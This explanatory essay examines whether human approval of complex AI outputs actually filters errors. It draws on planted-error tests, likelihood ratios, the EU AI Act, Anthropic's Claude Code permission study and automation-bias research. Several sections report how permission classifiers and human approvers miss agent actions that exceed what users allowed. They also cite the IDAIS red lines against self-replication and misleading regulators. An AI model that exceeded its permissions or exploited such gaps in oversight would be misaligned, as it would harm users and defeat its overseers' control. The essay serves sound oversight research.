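# Human approval of AI plans and outputs too complex for the approver to evaluate

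## What an approval is supposed to do

Human approval is one of the most common safeguards on artificial intelligence. An AI system produces code, a design, a plan or a scientific claim, and nobody may act on it until a particular person, the approver, agrees. The person or organization the AI works for is its principal. A programmer who accepts an AI's changes to her own software is both approver and principal, but a company can be the principal while one of its employees is the approver. Approval clearly makes sense when the approver can read the output and tell whether it is good. But AI systems now produce a great deal of work that approvers cannot judge and still approve.

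Suppose the director of a regional power grid serving about two million people has to decide whether to approve a new protection scheme. The scheme determines when the grid's relays act. Relays are devices that measure current and voltage and open a circuit breaker when they detect a fault, such as a short circuit. The relay nearest the fault should act first while the others wait, so that as few customers as possible lose power. If a relay acts too slowly, equipment burns. If it acts too readily, it cuts off a healthy line and shifts power to neighbouring lines, which may overload, and a local fault can grow into a regional blackout. The company's engineers used to work out the settings by hand from a few rules. The new scheme, designed by an AI, covers 4,000 relays and adjusts their settings to the state of the whole network. It does better than the old scheme in simulation. The engineers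 can work out what any one relay will do at a given moment, but none of them understands why the settings work together or can say under what conditions they wouldn't. The old scheme still works and could stay in place.

The AI in this case is honest, meaning that it says only what it believes and does not try to mislead anyone. It has told the director that the scheme is sound, but it can still be mistaken, for instance if its model of the grid leaves out how the older breakers behave in a hard frost.

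### Three jobs, one signature

The director's signature is supposed to stop bad schemes, which it can do only if she is more likely to reject a bad scheme than a good one. Turning down one proposal in ten at random looks strict but doesn't filter out bad schemes. The signature also authorises the scheme, making it the company's own act and allowing crews to load the settings into the relays. Finally, it establishes who is responsible for the decision, which investigators will want to know after a blackout.

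If the director can't tell a good scheme from a bad one, her approval no longer filters out the bad ones. It becomes a rubber-stamp approval, one that she would have given whether the output was good or bad. It still authorises the work, because the crews need only her signature, and it still fixes responsibility, because her name is still on the form. An auditor comparing the form with one from ten years ago, when the chief engineer had recalculated the settings herself, would see no difference.

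The person who signs the form may not be morally responsible for the outcome. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person is morally responsible for something only if she had the power to affect it, knew enough about the decision, and was in control of her own actions. On this account, the director is not responsible for a badly set relay that she had no way of recognising. She is responsible for the narrower decision to put into service a scheme that she knew nobody on her staff could judge.

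People in such roles seem to feel some of this themselves. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than those who had a meaningful choice. The director does have a choice, so the result applies only partly to her.

An inquiry after a blackout may not draw such fine distinctions. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but this one protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, uses the phrase to support its warning that organisations should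 not add a human to deflect accountability.

### Volume, difficulty and habit

An approval can be empty because there is too much to read. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) compared the income that welfare claimants had reported with tax records and issued debt notices where the two did not match. Employees were supposed to check the notices. EDPS reports that many passed them on without a proper review because management set targets for the number of notices and cared less about whether they were right. These employees had the power to stop a wrong notice and enough understanding to recognise one. In Poland, job-centre advisers could overrule an algorithm that sorted the unemployed into three groups and so determined how much help each would get. They had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. More staff and different orders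 from management would have helped a lot in both countries.

A different problem arises when the output is too difficult for the approver to evaluate. IBM built Watson for Oncology to recommend cancer treatments, and in a number of cases it recommended unsafe or incorrect ones. IBM counted on oncologists to catch these errors. According to the EDPS, many doctors lacked the time or the tools to challenge a recommendation, or did not understand well enough how the system had arrived at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded. Part of that argument depends on operators having to check a computer in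 real time, whereas the grid director has months. But the director is also worse at the task than the system she oversees, so the rest of the argument still applies to her.

Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to something else. If nothing bad follows, this may become a habit, which the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A related tendency is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves. Experimenters have found it in experienced professionals as well as novices.

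A rough way to tell these causes apart is to give the approver a single item, a good night's sleep and as long as she likes. If she now finds the errors, the cause was volume or habit, and a manager can address it by hiring people or changing the routine. The grid director would be no better able to find errors after a month. The main subject here is difficulty like hers, though it often brings volume and habit with it. Hard items take longer to read, so the queue grows, and an approver who never finds a fault because she could not have recognised one has little reason to keep looking.

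### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they list four conditions that must all hold for a person to do that. The EDPS has adopted these conditions in its guidance.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | The grid director |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that really changes the system or its effects | Has it: if she refuses, the old scheme stays |
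| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and know what would avert it | Lacks it |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on any of the available actions and carry it through | Has it |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests | Has them |

EDPS calls the third condition "agency", meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. The director meets this condition under either wording. Nobody is forcing her decision, and she would much rather not black out the region. She can refuse the scheme, but she doesn't know enough to tell whether she should, and without that knowledge, meeting the other three conditions does little good.

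The missing knowledge can also weaken the conditions that she seems to meet. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may leave its output alone if they expect to have no good explanation for overriding it. The director is in a worse position. Her board will ask her to explain a rejection but not an approval, and she could truthfully say only that she did not understand the scheme. She would have to give the same answer for any later scheme, good or bad.

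However, epistemic access does not require the director to understand the design. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer may be unsure or even ignorant about some aspects of the situation, as long as she knows enough to achieve her purpose. The director's purpose is to keep bad schemes out of service, so a test that bad schemes fail and good ones pass would be enough, even if she did not understand the relay settings. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much knowledge is enough, because it varies with the context. This seems right as philosophy, but it makes their list better for locating the fault in an approval step than for measuring how serious the fault is.

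### Who relies on approval today

The best-known legal rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many uses in areas such as education and credit scoring, and requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14 does not require sign-off on every output. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of what the article calls "automation bias".

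So the lawmakers considered knowledge as well as the power to stop the system. Sterz and colleagues compare the duties with their own conditions and find every condition represented except fitting intentions, which have little direct equivalent in the text.

None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and signed on 8 July 2026, amended the Act to delay the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. As of October 2026, only one had been published, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that has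 since been updated.

Article 14 may not even apply to the grid director. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of systems that are high-risk, such as one that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown, and systems that are not, such as one that forecasts demand. An AI that designs the protection but does not help run it resembles neither.

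The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Lawmakers required awareness of automation bias but did not address its causes, such as interface design, tiredness, workload, training and whether the reviewer has to answer for the result. Article 14 puts the duty on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, but the bias arises at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and decides how many cases each reviewer gets. A provider could well conclude that a warning notice is enough. Reducing the reviewers' workload might do more good, but it falls outside the wording because it doesn't raise awareness of the bias.

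Laux and Ruschemeier see a partial solution in Article 26 of the Act, which requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training and to support them. They think it plausible to read a duty about automation bias into that requirement. They also allow that the wording may be weak because psychologists are still unsure about the bias's causes and remedies, and that reviewers pushed to distrust a machine may start to reject good outputs. Enforcement would be hard in any case, because a single decision rarely proves bias. Showing that a reviewer went wrong also requires knowing the right decision, which nobody knows when nobody can evaluate the output.

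Even a perfect cure for automation bias would not help the director. People with this bias fail to look for evidence that they could have found and used. The director has examined the whole design and still cannot tell from it whether to sign.

Proposals about far more powerful systems also rely on human approval. In March 2024, a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading scientists, issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It says that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". The same limit applies to building new systems at least as capable as themselves. The statement has no legal force. FAR.AI, a research organisation, lists the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among the Beijing signatories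 on its page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

Another of the statement's red lines rules out systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they would cross the lines. Even if both red lines hold, and an honest AI proposes an improvement to itself and waits for an answer, somebody must still judge a change to a system that may understand the matter better than she does. The signatories want developers to demonstrate safety through rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, and an approver could rely on those where they exist. But the statement doesn't specify what she must know before she approves the change.

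Research on that gap is called scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at a task. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues used the term for the problem of training a system towards a goal that people can check only occasionally because checking takes too much time or money. By 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues published *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, the concern had shifted to whether people are able to check the work.

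## Testing whether an approver can tell good outputs from bad

An organisation can test whether its approvers are able to check the work by mixing outputs it knows to be bad with ordinary ones and counting how many of the bad ones the approvers stop. Airports, hospitals and forensic laboratories have tested their own staff this way. The calculations for interpreting the results come from medicine, where doctors have to decide how far to trust a negative test result.

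### Planting errors

A tester other than the approver prepares some good outputs and some bad ones, and must know which is which without relying on the approver's judgement. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, recommends working out the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy, and introducing one known error into another copy. Because the two copies differ in only one place, the tester can compare how approvers treat the same work with and without the error.

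She then feeds the items, unmarked, into the approver's normal queue and makes sure that approving a planted one has no effect outside the test. She measures the catch rate, which is the share of bad outputs that the approver rejects, and the false-rejection rate, which is the share of good outputs that the approver rejects. The catch rate means little on its own, because an approver can catch every error by rejecting everything. Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster for the DEF CON security conference, likewise proposes comparing how often people who approve AI agents' actions catch planted misbehaviour with how often they flag clean requests.

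The tester should count an error as caught only if the approver withholds approval, because people can notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones, but they rarely revised their own ratings.

### What an approval is worth

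The two rates combine into a single number, the likelihood ratio of an approval. It is the chance that the approver accepts a bad output divided by the chance that she accepts a good one:

likelihood ratio = (1 − catch rate) / (1 − false-rejection rate)

If the experts in *EduPanel* had been approvers, they would have approved 56% of the bad outputs and 90% of the good ones, a ratio of about 0.62. Doctors calculate the same ratio for a negative test result, with sensitivity in place of the catch rate and specificity in place of one minus the false-rejection rate. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* explains that a ratio of 1 means the test is uninformative. Likewise, an approval with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence about whether the output is good.

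The ratio shows how much an approval should change anyone's mind. Let p be the share of outputs that are bad before anybody reviews them, c the catch rate and f the false-rejection rate. A fraction p(1 − c) of all outputs is bad and gets through, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − f) is good and gets through. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an approved output is bad:

odds after approval = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − c) / (1 − f)]

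The first bracket holds the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives this form of Bayes' formula for medical tests. Suppose one output in ten is bad, so the prior odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 0.62 gives odds of 0.069, or a probability of about 6.5%. The review has cut the risk from 10% to about 6.5%, which is useful but probably less than most people expect from a signature. For comparison, Habibzadeh's example of a blood test for prostate cancer, with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 93%, has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 for a negative result.

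The ratio therefore also can't be lower than 1 − c, even if the approver rejects no good outputs. For example, an approver who catches half of the bad outputs can at best halve the odds.

Many organisations record only the approval rate, which doesn't show whether an approver can tell good outputs from bad. The rate equals p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f), where p is the share of outputs that are bad, c is the share of bad outputs the approver rejects, and f is the share of good outputs she rejects. It therefore depends on the quality of the work as well as her judgement. If 3% of outputs are bad, an approver who accepts 97% might be rejecting exactly the bad ones or rejecting 3% at random.

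### The permission prompts in Claude Code

The largest test of this kind on AI approvals comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and it used to ask the user's permission before most of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. In auto mode, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides in the user's place.

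Approval rates could not show whether users were checking anything, so Anthropic paid for an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed flat.

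Ordinary users turn down 3% of prompts, nearly all of which are presumably harmless, so 3% is the best available figure for the false-rejection rate. The ratio for a human approval is then the 0.864 approval rate for dangerous commands divided by the 0.97 rate for harmless ones, or about 0.89. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an approved command still has about a 1 in 1,120 chance of being dangerous.

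Calculating the ratio for the classifier also requires its false-rejection rate, which was 0.4% in Anthropic's earlier article, measured on 10,000 actions from its employees' work. That gives a ratio of 0.11, and the same 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1 in 9,000. But the ratio depends on the test items as well as the checker. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the extent of the permission was not. The system let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because the classifier never sees edits to files inside the project. Among the 160 actions it saw, the classifier missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. The ratio was therefore about 1.03, so on those tasks the classifier's approval was also no evidence that an action was good.

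| Who approves | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Likelihood ratio | A risk of 1 in 1,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.86 | 1 in 1,170 |
| A person, all sessions | 13.6% | 3% | 0.89 | 1 in 1,120 |
| A person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3% | 0.98 | 1 in 1,020 |
| The classifier, same commands | 89% | 0.4% | 0.11 | 1 in 9,000 |
| The classifier, ambiguous permissions | 29.7% | 31.9% | 1.03 | 1 in 970 |

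A company might keep both checks and have a person review whatever the classifier lets through. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands, and people refused 6 of those. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been independent, people should have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too. If 1,000 of a million commands were dangerous, the classifier would let about 110 of the dangerous ones through. A person reviewing everything that remained would stop about 6 of them and, at the usual rate, refuse about 30,000 harmless commands.

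There are good reasons to be careful with these figures. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published the results a week before it began making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval would not have harmed them, and people might well look harder at a command that could delete their own work. Anthropic also has some evidence from real use, drawn from sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the sessions.

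The human ratio also combines a catch rate from paid testers with a rejection rate from ordinary users. Mixing the two groups has a limited effect, because the testers' ratio would have been at least 0.864 even if they had never refused a harmless command. The catch rate matters more. If people working on their own code caught 60% of dangerous commands, the ratio would be about 0.41 and their approval would be worth having.

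Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that people tire of confirming every step and that auto mode is better, but noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but this advice makes sense only if those users are much more careful than the people in its study.

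### Errors that careful reading does not reveal

The planted commands in Anthropic's study were plainly dangerous. Anyone with a little knowledge of computers who read them would presumably have refused, so the experiment measured whether people were paying attention. The grid director might catch every one of those commands and still have no idea whether her relays will work together in a storm, so her test has to use errors that a person can read without noticing.

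In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python completed short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed all the automatic checks. Participants had been warned that those checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking approvers how sure they are is a poor substitute for testing them.

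Inattention does not explain most of these failures. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum. In 23 cases this checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 35 cases participants ran a test that exposed the defect, but in 5 of those they looked at the result and did not understand what it meant. One task involved a billing program that ignored refunds. Participants could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero, but not by entering a cancelled charge. A person has to understand the task to think of the refund test. Beginners resolved about 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people.

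Experts can also miss most of the errors in work they review. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three papers, each with nine major methodological errors inserted, to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper. Short training courses had little effect, and reviewers found an average of 3.0 in the third paper.

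The catch rate varied too much within each experiment for an organisation to adopt a single figure from either. In the Python study it ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. In *EduPanel* it rose from 29% to 55% as the planted errors grew from two points to four. A test therefore has to include errors of different kinds and sizes, and the tester should report the catch rate for each kind. An average over easy and hard errors can seem acceptable even when the approver misses every error of the kind that would cause a blackout.

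### Why users reject 39% of plans

Claude Code also presents plans for approval before starting a task, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Users are clearly reading at least enough of the plans to object. This difference does not establish that approval works for plans and fails only for small, repetitive decisions.

A user's overall rejection rate doesn't show whether she can tell good plans from bad. Suppose one plan in ten is bad. A user who rejects 90% of the bad plans and a third of the good ones rejects 39% overall, and the ratio of her approval rate for bad plans to her approval rate for good ones is 0.15. A user who rejects 39% of plans whatever their quality also rejects 39% overall, but her ratio is 1. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies signal detection theory to decisions made with AI. The theory separates a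 person's sensitivity (how well she distinguishes one kind of item from the other) from her criterion (how much evidence she wants before she decides), so a high rejection rate may show only that her criterion is strict.

People often reject plans because they want something else. A user may prefer a different library or a smaller change, or may see the plan and realise that she asked for the wrong thing. These are good reasons to reject a plan, and approval is useful for finding out what the user wants. But these rejections don't show whether she would notice that a plan deletes a backup before the new copy is complete. To find out, Anthropic would have to plant that error in some plans and see whether users rejected them more often than the same plans without it.

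### Making test items that nobody on the staff can judge

Planting errors seems to require someone who can recognise them, which is exactly what the grid company lacks. There are several ways round this.

One way to get a test item with a known error is to plant the error. An engineer who does not understand the whole scheme can still make it worse by changing it so that, for one kind of fault, a distant relay acts before the nearest one. She can then run a simulation to confirm that more customers lose power. But she can plant only errors that she can think of, and the director is worried about the ones that nobody on the staff would think of. A high catch rate on planted errors is therefore only weak evidence that an approver can tell good outputs from bad, though a low rate is strong evidence that the approver can't.

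The company can also test approvers on past cases whose outcomes are now known. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists on 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and at least two further years without disease had confirmed the normal cases. Some of the cancers came from scans that a radiologist had originally passed as clear. The grid company could similarly use settings that engineers approved and that later contributed to a blackout, with the names and dates changed.

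If outside experts can evaluate outputs that the approver can't, they can supply the correct answers for the test. Researchers on scalable oversight call this arrangement "sandwiching". *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a non-expert supervising a capable AI, while an expert who can reliably evaluate the result takes no part in the work and judges it afterwards. In this test, the approver is the non-expert, and the items come from a field that the expert understands better than she does. We can only guess whether her catch rate on these items carries over to problems that nobody can evaluate.

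Sometimes no single expert can judge the whole output, but specialists can rule out parts of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) bases an evaluation method on experts who cannot name the right answer but can say that a particular option is definitely wrong. A specialist in old circuit breakers might be certain that one scheme would fail in a frost but unable to vouch for any other. The company could then measure the catch rate but not the false-rejection rate, because it would have known bad items but no known good ones. The catch rate is still useful because it alone sets a limit on how good the approval can be.

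Even a fallible reference can help if its error rates are known. Habibzadeh gives an example in which a new medical test appears to have a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 77% when compared with an older, imperfect test. Correcting for the older test's errors raises these to 95% and 80%. The correction works only if the two tests' errors are independent. If an approver and an outside reviewer find the same things difficult, they will agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the correction will overstate the approver's accuracy.

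### How to hide the items, and how many to use

People behave differently when they know they are being tested. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, a separate quality division therefore invents cases, with false names and police paperwork, and submits them as ordinary evidence. Some samples come from outside vendors with a certificate giving the correct answer. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the division submitted 973 such cases between 2015 and 2018 and that analysts recognized only 51 as tests.

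Many airports use software that projects images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real baggage, partly to identify screeners who miss too many. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images. But when the researchers showed screeners a sample of the images, the screeners judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore have detected some of the images only because they looked fake. An error that an engineer plants in an AI's design to test an approver could stand out in the same way.

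Planted errors must also be rare if real ones are. Evans and colleagues slipped their 100 mammograms into a hospital's normal work over nine months, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same cases in a laboratory session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. The likelihood ratio for an all-clear was 0.38 in the clinic and 0.16 in the laboratory, so an all-clear was weaker evidence in the clinic. Part of the gap may come from the setting rather than from how common the cancers were. Either way, a company that tests its approvers in a workshop where half the items contain errors will probably overestimate how well they catch errors in their normal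 work.

The number of items to plant depends on what the company hopes to show. With 100 bad items and 100 good ones, an approver with the rates from *EduPanel* would have a ratio of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.75. With 25 of each, the interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.90, so the approver could be anything from a useful check to a nearly worthless one. If planted errors make up 1% of the queue, planting 100 of them requires 10,000 items, which is feasible for permission prompts but not for relay schemes.

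An approver with a perfect score may still miss some errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends a "rule of three" for side effects that never appear in a trial with more than 30 patients. If none of n patients has the side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. By the same rule, an approver who catches all of 60 planted errors may still miss as many as one in twenty. To show that she misses no more than one in a hundred, the company would need to plant about 300 errors, and she would have to catch them all.

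Showing that an approval is weak takes far fewer items. The grid director sees a new scheme only once in several years, so the company can't hide tests in her queue, and she will know when she is being tested. Suppose it gives her ten altered schemes anyway, each with a different kind of fault, and she catches none. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives an exact formula for small samples, by which the 95% upper limit on her catch rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 26% when n is 10. Her approval could then reduce the odds of a bad scheme by about a quarter at most, even under test conditions more favourable than her real job.

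## Why approvers say yes to what they cannot judge

An approver who knows she can't judge an output could refuse to sign it, but people regularly approve work they haven't checked or can't check. Psychologists have several explanations, and much of the evidence concerns automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of it from January 2015 to April 2025. The paper calls automation bias a critical challenge in fields such as healthcare and law, but notes that research on modern AI at work is still limited. The classic experiments are older and come from aviation. Participants could do the tasks themselves, such as reading a gauge, so the results apply only partly to someone like the grid director.

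### Relying on a system that is usually right

Agreeing with a good system is often sensible. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical AI that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly under the supervision of doctors who get 80% right, and raises the question of how the doctors could know when to overrule it. Suppose each diagnosis is a yes-or-no question and the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's. The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 18% of cases, and the doctor is right and the AI wrong in 8%, so the AI is right in about 69% of their disagreements. Unless the doctor can tell when she is the one who is right, she will make the fewest mistakes by always accepting the AI's diagnosis. But she would then approve wrong diagnoses as readily as correct ones, which gives her approval a likelihood ratio of 1, even though deferring is the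 best she can do for each patient.

People also defer when they have better evidence in front of them. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed this with simulated flight tasks, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

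Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Skitka calls these errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine has announced nothing. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six, although a look at the gauges or the map would have shown that the instructions were wrong.

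If each instruction had been a request for approval, the students would have approved 65% of the bad ones and about 94% of the good ones, for a likelihood ratio of about 0.69. Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments tended to make more errors of both kinds.

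Pilots made similar mistakes in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the warning system then gave a false fire message, almost all the pilots shut down the engine, although they said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots describing their decisions were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An approver may therefore sincerely but wrongly believe that they checked something.

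### Attention drawn elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in 2010 that errors of omission and commission both depend largely on attention. People with several tasks give less attention to the one a machine usually handles well and more to those they have to do themselves. In Skitka's experiment, the joystick task never stopped, while the gauges seemed to need watching only if the aid failed. A student might not look at a gauge, or might look without taking in what it showed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not solve the problem.

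Some obvious remedies do little. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Students did not make significantly fewer errors when they were told they must verify every instruction, when the word "Verify" was added to each instruction on the screen, or when they worked in pairs. The last result is discouraging for organisations that rely on two signatures, but these pairs worked side by side, and two approvers working separately might do better.

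Students who were taught about automation bias and its two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This offers some support for the AI Act's emphasis on awareness of automation bias. But these students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as the others.

### An answer already on the screen

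Seeing an answer can pull people's own judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which draws together research on automation and human judgement, points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. It suggests that approvers record a view before seeing the AI's recommendation.

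Radiologists can usually form their own view, but a wrong suggestion still affects them. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

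| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. It helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. A hospital with a good AI might therefore see little benefit in paying for experienced radiologists, because its AI would rarely be wrong.

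These figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a pilot study from July 2026 that made that comparison. Ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

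The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. In those cases, the readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. These changes are small compared with the drop in sensitivity. Eye movements are only a rough measure of attention, but the readers seem to have examined the images nearly as much as before and reached a different conclusion, so looking harder might not have helped them much.

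### Fluent answers

People also judge an answer by how well it reads. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Fluency may be some evidence that a human author knows the subject, but it is very weak evidence that an AI is right, because an AI can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. An approver who can't follow the content may still have only the style to judge by.

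Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, they gave a total of 1,372 participants puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Across all three, they followed 73.2% of its wrong answers, rejected 19.7% and found the right answer, and rejected the other 7.1% but still got the puzzle wrong.

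How often people followed right answers matters too, because together the two rates give the likelihood ratio of their acceptance:

| Experiment | Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 79.8% | 92.7% | 0.86 |
| Second, no time limit | 74.6% | 80.3% | 0.93 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% | 67.4% | 1.07 |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 80.0% | 87.6% | 0.91 |
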